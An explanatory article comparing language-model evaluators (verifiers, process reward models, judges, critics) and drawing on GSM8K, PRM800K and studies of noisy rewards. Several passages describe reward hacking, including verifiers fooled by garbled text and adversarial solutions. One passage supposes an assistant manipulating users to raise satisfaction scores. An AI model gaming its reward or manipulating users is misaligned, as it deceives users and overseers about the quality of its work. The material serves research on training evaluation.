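# Critics, verifiers, LLM judges and process reward models: how they differ

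## Four kinds of evaluator and the questions that separate them

A large language model in training writes far more text than people can read, so its developers leave most of the assessment to an evaluator, which is a second model or an ordinary program that assesses the first model's output. The model being assessed is called the generator. Research papers use four main names for evaluators (critic, verifier, judge and process reward model), but they use them loosely. One team may call an evaluator a verifier while another calls the same kind of evaluator a judge, so readers who rely on the name alone will often be wrong about what the evaluator returns and how it can be used.

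### Rewards, selection and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning uses an evaluator's assessments to change the generator itself. In the loop Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the generator (called the policy in this setting) answers a batch of prompts, and an evaluator gives each answer a numerical reward. An optimiser then adjusts the generator's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. Many methods compare each reward with an average. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, the generator writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers get 1 and two get 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the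 generator learns nothing from that prompt. The evaluator affects the weights only through the reward, so a generator can learn to raise its reward without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

No program can compute the reward for qualities like helpfulness, so developers learn it from people. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then add a small output layer to a language model so that it gives each answer a single score, and train this reward model to score preferred answers higher. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the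 preferred answer. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to one with a score of 1, not that it is right or even good.

Best-of-N selection does not change the generator's weights. The generator writes N answers, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that spend extra computation on a single query. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) sampled 96 solutions to each grade-school math problem in a set. Choosing the most common final answer left 22.3% of the problems wrong. Weighting each solution by a learned evaluator's score, a slight refinement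 of best-of-N, reduced that to 14.8%.

Precision and recall describe the mistakes of an evaluator that accepts or rejects answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. If 50 of 100 solutions are right, and the evaluator accepts 45 of those along with 5 wrong ones, precision and recall are both 0.9. On harder problems, where only 10 of 100 solutions are right, the same error rates mean that it accepts 9 right solutions and 9 wrong ones. Recall is still 0.9, but precision drops to 0.5.

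So a precision figure means little without the generator's success rate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract this rate from the precision and call the result verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy improves if the generator keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an answer. In both cases above, the gain is 0.4.

An evaluator's precision can be much higher than its recall. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reach a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93, mostly because they reject right answers in an unexpected format. On general-science questions, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. High recall doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is useful either. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the smaller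 of two model-based evaluators of code had slightly higher recall but lower precision than the larger one, and it supplied poor training rewards. However, each evaluator was used in only one training run, so the comparison can't establish that lower precision was the cause.

### Three questions

Three questions separate the four kinds of evaluator better than their names do: what signal trained the evaluator, what it returns, and who or what acts on the result.

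A verifier judges a whole answer as correct or incorrect, or estimates the probability that it is correct. Some verifiers are programs that need no training, such as a checker that compares the final answer with a key, or a set of unit tests for code. Others are models trained on solutions labeled right or wrong. If those labels record only whether the final answer was right, the verifier is an outcome reward model (ORM). A selection procedure uses the verdicts to pick an answer, or a training run uses them as rewards, and people seldom read them individually.

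A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution and is trained on labels for individual steps. The meaning of these labels varies. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so the score estimates whether the solution is still sound at that point. In the version Lambert describes, each step is labelled −1, 0 or 1 for its own correctness. Selection procedures and training runs can use PRM scores before the solution is finished. In one of their training methods, Uesato and colleagues had the generator propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there.

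A PRM and an ORM can have the same form of output and differ in how their training labels were made. In that same study, both were language models that predicted a "correct" or "incorrect" token after every step. The ORM's training data labeled every step by whether the final answer was correct, while people who had read the steps provided the PRM's labels.

A judge is a language model that rates answers, most often by choosing the better of two. Often the model has no special training for the job, and a prompt supplies the criteria. The prompt for MT-Bench, a test of chat models, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is told to write a short explanation and then give one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Judges can also score answers one at a time, which *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls "pointwise" as opposed to "pairwise"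 judging. People use the verdicts to compare models or as preference data for training, in place of human choices.

A critic writes a free-text critique that points out what is wrong with an answer. There is no single correct critique to compare against, so the training signal is harder to obtain. *Critique-RL* (2025) has the generator answer, the critic comment, and the generator revise, then bases the critic's reward on the correctness of the first and revised answers. A person or the generator itself reads the critique. A best-of-N procedure cannot use it, because it cannot rank answers by free text. Precision and recall are also defined differently for a critic. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports.

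### One problem, two solutions

Pens cost $3 each. Ana buys 4 and pays with $20. How much change does she get?

- Solution A: 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8.
- Solution B: 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8.

Both solutions reach the right answer, $8, but Solution A makes two errors that cancel. Its product is 2 too high, and the result of its subtraction is 2 too high for that product. The table gives a plausible output for each evaluator, with invented step scores.

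| Evaluator | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Correct | Correct |
| Step scorer (PRM) | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Pairwise judge | Loses to B | Beats A |
| Critic | "4 × 3 is 12, not 14, and 20 − 14 is 6, not 8. The final answer is right only because the errors cancel." | "No errors found." |

The answer checker checks only the last number. If solutions A and B are in a GRPO group with two others that end in wrong answers, A and B each get an advantage of +1. Training then makes the bad arithmetic more likely along with the good. Whether the checker has made a mistake depends on what its designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi argue that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

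A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right is called a trace error. Uesato and colleagues measured how often these errors occurred in one of their models, which had seen worked solutions only in a five-example prompt and was then trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. About 20% of its right-answer solutions contained at least one wrong step, though the estimate ranges from 8% to 32% depending on whether both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong. This is why *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding wrong steps as different abilities, and recommends measuring them separately.

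The step scorer catches the error in Solution A, but its scores don't show what went wrong. A score of 0.04 could mean bad multiplication or a misread price. The scores also don't show that the final answer of $8 is right, which matters to someone who only needs the answer. The meaning of a score also depends on the labels used to train the scorer. Suppose a third solution ran 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 6. Its second step subtracts correctly but uses the wrong total from the first. Labels that judge each step on its own would mark the second step correct, while the labels of Uesato and colleagues would mark it incorrect because the solution had already gone wrong.

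An ORM's score for Solution A is harder to predict. Its training labels would mark both steps as correct, but Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. They were surprised, and warned that the effect might be peculiar to their dataset of simple problems. If it holds for other datasets, an ORM could well give Solution A a low score.

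The judge ranks B above A without determining whether either is correct, and it would also pick a winner between two wrong solutions. A judge that compared only the final answers might call A and B a tie.

Of the four evaluators, the critic returns the most information, but its critique has to be converted into a number before a training run can use it as a reward. The faults it describes also may not be real. A critic could object just as fluently to a sound step in Solution B, so somebody would have to check each objection.

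### Unsettled names

Few authors follow a single scheme for naming evaluators. Uesato and colleagues describe reward models as "also known as verifiers" and include PRMs among them. Gupta and Joshi classify both prompted judges and PRMs as verifiers. A heading in *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reads "LLM Judgers as Generative Verifiers".

Other papers distinguish the terms, but in different ways. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use dictionary definitions, by which a judge "forms an overall opinion and assigns a decision", whereas a verifier "confirms the truth or correctness of something". But they also grant that standard judges can serve as verifiers, and their own verifier is a prompted language model that scores two candidates side by side, which many other authors would call a judge.

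*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) instead contrasts PRMs with critic models. Both assess the steps of a solution, but a PRM assigns scores and a critic model gives its evaluation "in textual form". This distinction is more useful because it is based on what the evaluator returns. However, the Critic in the paper's system acts as both verifier and critic. It decides whether a solution is correct, and when it finds an error, it sends its reasons back to the generator for another attempt.

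The word "critic" has an older and quite different meaning in actor-critic learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods. There, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, a model that predicts how much reward the policy will receive from the current point on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the terms to language models, where the actor writes the tokens and the critic estimates the expected quality of the full answer. The standard version of this critic outputs one number per token and no text. Training subtracts the prediction from the actual result, and the difference shows which parts of an answer did better than expected.

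Solution A shows how far predicting the reward is from judging a step. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and the generator usually subtracts correctly. After "4 × 3 = 14", the value function should predict a low reward, perhaps 0.05, because the generator will probably write 6 next. Instead it writes 8, so the reward is 1 and the second step gets an advantage of 0.95. Training then strongly reinforces a step that a PRM would score near zero. The value function is still working as intended, because it is meant to forecast the reward for this particular generator.

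In some recent actor-critic systems, the critic produces text. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, by Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), the critic reasons in text before giving a whole number from 0 to 10, though training uses only the number. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, by Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), the critic writes a critique of each action, the same underlying model uses it to revise the action, and training moves the policy towards the revised version. Hong, Liu and colleagues say this critic "can be considered an instance of" a PRM, although it returns no scores.

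## The GSM8K verifier and automatic checkers

In 2021, a language model could write a fluent solution to a school math problem and still get it wrong, because an early mistake usually made the later steps wrong too and the model could not go back and correct it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had the model make many attempts and trained a second model to pick the best one. They used GPT-3 models, mainly with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They also built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

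### Training on final answers

The training pipeline has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier on the labeled solutions for one epoch.

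The second stage produces about 750,000 labeled solutions without anybody having to read one.

The generator's training stops early because the verifier can only pick a correct solution if the samples contain one. With further training, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but its samples grew more alike, and fewer problems had at least one correct solution among 100 samples.

The verifier is also a GPT-3 model, by default a copy of the generator, with a small addition that lets it output the probability that a solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained it to predict text as well as correctness, which made it a better verifier. At test time, the verifier scores 100 solutions to a new problem, and the highest-scoring one is used as the answer (best-of-N selection).

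With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" equates this gain with a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. That figure is from 2021, applies to GPT-3 models on one dataset, and doesn't count the extra computation at test time. If the computation per solution is proportional to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as writing one with the large model, not including the verifier's.

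The verifier also gave no benefit when the training set was small. The authors thought this was because it overfit, learning the particular correct answers faster than it learned what correct reasoning looks like. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspected that even successful verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

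### A score for every token, a label for every solution

The GSM8K verifier is an outcome reward model because every token in a solution gets the same training label, set by the final answer. Its output looks even more fine-grained than a process reward model's, since it makes a prediction after every token. The term "outcome reward model" does not appear in the paper.

The verifier is trained to minimise the squared difference between each prediction and its label, so the ideal score partway through a solution is the average label for that opening. This average is the share of the generator's solutions with that opening that end in the right answer. If 70 out of 100 such solutions end correctly, the ideal score is 0.7. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues describe the token-level verifier as a value function. A low score halfway through could mean that the solution already contains an error,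 or only that the generator usually fails on the remaining steps. Labels for individual steps can be used to distinguish these cases, and OpenAI later compared them directly with labels based on the final answer.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also tests a verifier that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level verifier, which makes a prediction after every token, ended up ahead. The paper hypothesises that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. However, the single-prediction verifier reached a similar level when trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The advantage of token-level prediction may therefore have come largely from its resistance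 to overfitting, so it is weak evidence that the verifier understood individual steps.

In one of the paper's examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct final answer but an error in its reasoning, even though such solutions count as correct under final-answer labels. This fits what Uesato and colleagues later found about their outcome reward model, but it is one hand-picked example.

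### When more samples hurt

More samples give the verifier more chances to find a correct solution. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of a wider search.

As an invented example, suppose that for a certain problem, one sample in 500 is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every right one. A batch of 100 samples has an 18% chance of containing at least one of these. With 400 samples the chance is 55%, and with 3,200 it is over 99%. Picking the highest-scoring sample from a large enough batch therefore finds the verifier's worst mistakes, even though the generator's weights never change and it hasn't learned to exploit the verifier.

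Voting gives some protection against a single wrong solution with a very high score. The procedure can take the top few solutions and choose their most common final answer, instead of returning the top solution. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

### Automatic checkers as rewards

The program that labeled the GSM8K training solutions was itself a verifier. When an answer key is available, developers can use such a program as the reward in training instead of a learned model. Common automatic checkers include exact-match checkers, which compare the answer with the key character by character, and symbolic checkers, which parse both as mathematics and test whether they are equivalent, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. For code, the checker runs the generated code on unit tests, each of which gives an input and the expected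 result.

Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, it became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO and rewards for correct outcomes in math and code, and reached frontier-level performance at relatively low cost. This kind of checker is harder to game than a learned reward model. People still supply the standard of correctness, but earlier in the process. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that human influence remains in the answer or test suite attached to each task.

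Checkers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a sorting program that fails on an empty list but passes every test because no test includes one. A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects, such as "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours".

False negatives and false positives affect training differently. Suppose a GRPO group has two right answers and two wrong ones. If the checker rejects one of the right answers (a false negative), the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so training discourages the rejected right answer as strongly as the wrong ones. If the checker instead accepts one of the wrong answers (a false positive), that answer and the two right ones each get +0.58, so training encourages a mistake. On a hard problem where only one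 answer in the group is right, a false negative makes every reward zero, and the generator learns nothing from its one success. False positives can also lead to reward hacking if the checker reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi report that programs that compare math answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on solutions from a strong reasoning model. On the hardest of four datasets, recall fell to 0.78. Recall also fell as the generator got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the model's answer or the answer key as the main cause of false negatives, and adds that developers often leave hard-to-check problems out of training.

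A language model can recognise many of the equivalent answers that a program misses. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a small language model rechecked answers the program had rejected. A generator trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on a set of math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the program alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to check.

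But a verifier that does better on a fixed test can do worse in training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for verification, its precision and recall both rose, yet the generator trained with the new hybrid peaked at only 55.6%. Fine-tuned verifiers were especially prone to reward hacking. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while those that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool. A fixed test can miss such weaknesses because it includes only answers collected in advance, whereas the generator keeps producing new answers during training, which reinforces any that the verifier wrongly accepts.

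### "Verifier" as the name of a role

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use four quite different evaluators under the heading "Verifiers". Their paper is about training models to state a confidence, so that a system can hold back the answers most likely to be wrong. To do this they need to know which answers are right, and the method of finding out depends on the dataset:

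| Task | "Verifier" |
|---|---|
| Questions that require several facts | Exact match with the key |
| Math | Math-Verify, a symbolic checker |
| Trivia, common sense and science | A language model that answers YES or NO |
| Short Python programs | Execution of test cases |

The text mentions three types but lists these four. The language model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model not trained as a verifier. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, but not the generator's reasoning. Luo and colleagues call it "LLM-as-a-Judge", but it does the same job as the exact-match program, with more tolerance for wording, and doesn't compare two candidates or rate style. All four evaluators return a verdict on correctness, so "verifier" here means anything that does this, regardless of how it is built.

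### How much error training tolerates

Every practical verifier makes mistakes, so developers need to know how many errors training can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested this by deliberately corrupting unit-test results. In its main experiment, each time the generator wrote a group of programs for a problem, the researchers flipped all of the group's test results together with probability p. They then evaluated the trained model with the true tests. Performance stayed within about 1 percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped sharply at 40% and above. These estimates are rough. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

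The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance for noise. Flipping a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the generator receives (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A, on average. At 20% noise the average is 0.6A, which is weaker but still in the right direction, and at 50% it is zero. Flipping single programs or single tests scrambles the ranking within a group instead of reversing it. At 10% noise, this did somewhat more damage than flipping whole groups, though each result comes from only two runs.

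Random flips are a mild kind of error because the researchers drew them afresh each time a problem came up. A real checker with a wrong answer key repeats the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied such repeated mistakes in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that a math model learned nearly as well from entirely wrong keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong keys and removed about 16% of them, most of which were correct. When they trained the model on only the wrong keys that remained, its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when they rewarded it merely for putting its answer in the required format. They also found real mistakes in 62% of 600 sampled database-query problems, and training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

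The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. When 10% of the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5%, not far from the small losses under random flips. Their larger losses came at much higher error rates, and the two papers also used different tasks. Still, there is good reason to expect repeated errors to do more harm than random ones at the same rate, because they don't average out.

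In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) moved from deliberate corruption to the errors that real evaluators make. Their tasks are medical, legal and financial questions with no single right answer. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion. For the medical questions, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first and last criteria scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. Many authors would call a model used this way a judge.

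The paper ranks verifiers in three tiers. The top tier is an oracle that always gives the true verdict, which nobody can build. The second tier consists of three expensive frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), called "golden" verifiers, which serve as the reference. They are imperfect, and on a sample of medical criteria all three gave the same verdict only 81.5% of the time. The bottom tier consists of the training-time verifiers, which supply the rewards. The researchers screened 52 models for this tier and chose 12. After training, the golden verifiers scored the resulting generators.

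The next table shows some results on hard medical questions. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, measures how well a training verifier agrees with the golden verifiers. The last two columns give the final scores of generators with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training verifier | F1 | 8B generator | 1.7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
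| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

In some cases, training worked even when the verifier often disagreed with the golden verifiers. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with them much less than Gemma 4 31B did, but the larger generator still improved from 0.16 to 0.29 when trained with it. LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to chance, helped the larger generator a little but ruined the smaller one, whose responses shrank to about one token. Qwen3 8B produced the strangest result. It matched Gemma 4 26B on F1, yet both generators ended up worse than before training, and the authors couldn't explain why.

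F1 may predict so poorly partly because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If a lenient verifier wrongly credits every response in a group with meeting the same criterion, all their rewards rise equally, and subtracting the mean removes the error. A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can do more harm if those mistakes change which responses score higher.

Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all the datasets, generators trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of only 1 point below those trained with the best verifier for each setting. But Gemma 4 26B was chosen after the results were known, and no generator was trained with a golden verifier, so the experiments don't show whether the expensive models would have done better.

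Plesner and colleagues state other limits that weaken the claim in their paper's subtitle, "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards". They don't identify an error rate below which training is safe. They trained only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with one GRPO setup and no controlled repeats. They measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, which may not reflect a verifier's errors on the generator's responses later in training. They also didn't test specifically for reward hacking. On the legal and financial tasks, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every training verifier, and they couldn't tell whether the added text was useful detail or padding that the graders rewarded.

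### Verdicts and human oversight

A verdict without an explanation works well when a program acts on it. The program can use verdicts to select one of 100 solutions, reward millions of answers in a training run, or block a code change that fails its tests. Researchers have since trained similar verifiers for the longer tasks that coding agents do.

A person deciding whether to trust a particular verdict does need an explanation. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier rated a correct solution as incorrect. They could only guess that the problem's wording, which included both "4 times" and "4 potatoes", had confused it. They also colored each token by its score to make the verifier easier to interpret. In another example, the score fell sharply after the solution gave $64 as the total spent, when the amounts were $64, $16 and $8. The color shows roughly where to look, but the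 reader still has to add the amounts to find the error.

A failed unit test is more helpful than a verifier's score alone, because it comes with an input and the expected output. A passed test or a score of 0.97 gives a person no reason to look further, even when the solution is wrong.

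## PRM800K and the scoring of single steps

Checking a final answer takes almost no effort, but the result applies to the solution as a whole. A reward model trained on such results has to learn which step made a solution wrong without being shown. People can read the steps and mark the error, though this takes time and some skill in math. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used about 10,000 such step labels in 2022, and OpenAI released a dataset of 800,000, called PRM800K, in 2023. Both teams compared a PRM trained on human labels with an ORM trained on final answers, but they reached different conclusions about whether the human labels led to more right answers.

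### What the DeepMind annotators marked

Uesato and colleagues worked with GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to their paper, although their ORM made a prediction after every step, as their PRM did, while the usual ORM makes one at every token. The table compares the training labels of their ORM and PRM for solutions A and B of the pens problem, and for a new solution C that multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly.

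| Solution | ORM labels | PRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8 | correct, correct | incorrect, incorrect |
| B: 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | correct, correct | correct, correct |
| C: 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 6 | incorrect, incorrect | correct, incorrect |

The outcome labels credit the bad multiplication in A and penalise the good one in C. Over many samples these mistakes partly average out, because solutions that begin with 4 × 3 = 12 reach the right answer more often than those that begin with 4 × 3 = 14.

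Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if its information was wrong, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, which required them to find the same first mistake as the authors in at least three of four solutions. The team later discarded the work of four annotators who often disagreed with the others. The remaining data covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The team had chosen problems where the generator's most common answer was wrong, to get the most from a small budget.

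On the training problems, annotators agreed about the first wrong step 92% of the time. Solutions with right final answers were harder to judge: two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. In one case, an annotator rejected a solution because it had a blank step before the final answer, though the authors considered it correct. This disagreement makes every trace-error figure in the study imprecise.

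### Similar answers, different reasoning

The comparison covered both how to train the generator and how to choose among its answers. Some generators first learned to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K, while others saw worked solutions only in a five-example prompt. In the table, the lower end of each bracketed range is the trace error when both annotators had to find a mistake, and the upper end is the trace error when only one had to.

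| Generator's training | How an answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompt, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions, then RL on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
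| Written solutions, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, training on final answers alone led to wrong final answers on 23.5% of questions, close to the 22.3% from imitating written solutions. It needed only one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds, but it produced more bad reasoning. In one example, chosen for its absurdity, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

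Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. They compare a trace error of 3.8% after training against the PRM with 12.4% at best after reinforcement learning directly on final answers. But the 12.4% figure applies only to generators that started from a prompt. A generator that first learned from written solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% when an ORM chose among its samples. Every system in the study with a trace error below 6% used a reward model to pick its answers, and its generator had either imitated written solutions or trained against a reward model. Human step labels were one way to achieve low trace error, but the study doesn't show that they were necessary.

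The ORM did so well partly because it had learned something close to checking steps. Across all steps in the validation set, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Its predictions also matched the step labels more often at the last step, where the two sets of labels differ only if a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer.

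The authors suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can solve the whole problem internally to check the answer. The trace errors support this explanation. For the generator trained on written solutions, replacing majority voting with an ORM reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only among solutions with right answers, so an ORM that detected only right answers should not have lowered it much.

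This depends on the fact that wrong steps in math seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad conduct may improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users could raise their reported satisfaction, and an ORM trained on satisfaction would then learn to give manipulation high scores.

Later researchers have tried to get step scores from outcome labels on purpose. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines a response's reward as a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under a reference model. Computing the same ratio over the first part of a response gives a score for that part. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared several PRMs by how often they picked a correct answer to 500 competition problems. The log-ratio method averaged 49.6%, slightly below majority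 voting at 50.2%. The paper's own method, which also learns step scores from outcomes, averaged 55.2%.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, moved from grade-school problems to MATH, a much harder dataset of competition problems. The team kept 500 problems for testing, a set now known as MATH-500, and used the other 12,000 for training. The team's PRM800K dataset contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, about 80 times as many labels as the DeepMind team had.

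Labelers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. In the paper, neutral is for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The instructions to labelers instead reserve it for steps that are correct but add nothing, such as a restatement of the problem. The neutral category let Lightman and colleagues wait until they scored solutions to decide whether to count these steps as good or bad.

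A step can get a negative label even if it is true. The instructions told labelers to mark a step as bad if it was gibberish, irrelevant or an obvious dead end, or if they would need pencil and paper to check it because the solution hadn't explained it well enough. But a step in a direction that eventually failed could get the top rating if a smart person might reasonably have tried it. The labels therefore record whether a careful reader would accept a step at that point in the solution, which is broader than whether the step is true.

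One entry in the dataset concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the model's solution restate the task and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeler rated both neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, but that product is 320,000, and the labeler rated the step negative. Nobody labeled the remaining steps, because in the main phase of the project labelers stopped at the first error.

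Labeling steps only up to the first mistake made the comparison with outcome labels simpler. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Lightman and colleagues add that stopping at the first mistake keeps the human effort similar for both methods on tasks without an answer key, since showing that a solution is wrong requires finding a mistake in it anyway.

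The team also selected which solutions people would label. It repeatedly retrained a PRM on the labels collected so far and used it to find convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. Such a solution must contain an error that the current PRM has missed, so labelling it helps correct a known weakness, while labelling a solution full of obvious mistakes would improve the PRM little. The answer key therefore helped select solutions for the dataset, even though people labelled the steps.

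Reading this many solutions is expensive, so some teams now use people only to check a model's labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for information before answering, used a language model to label the steps. The researchers then labeled 50 sampled runs themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps.

### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the PRM's probabilities that each step is correct:

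score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With the invented step scores used earlier for the pens problem, solution A gets 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 and solution B gets 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.95. Solution C, with a good first step and a bad second one, might get 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.03. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so a single step with a very low score gives the whole solution a very low score. In the greatest-common-factor example, the solution's score was 0.011.

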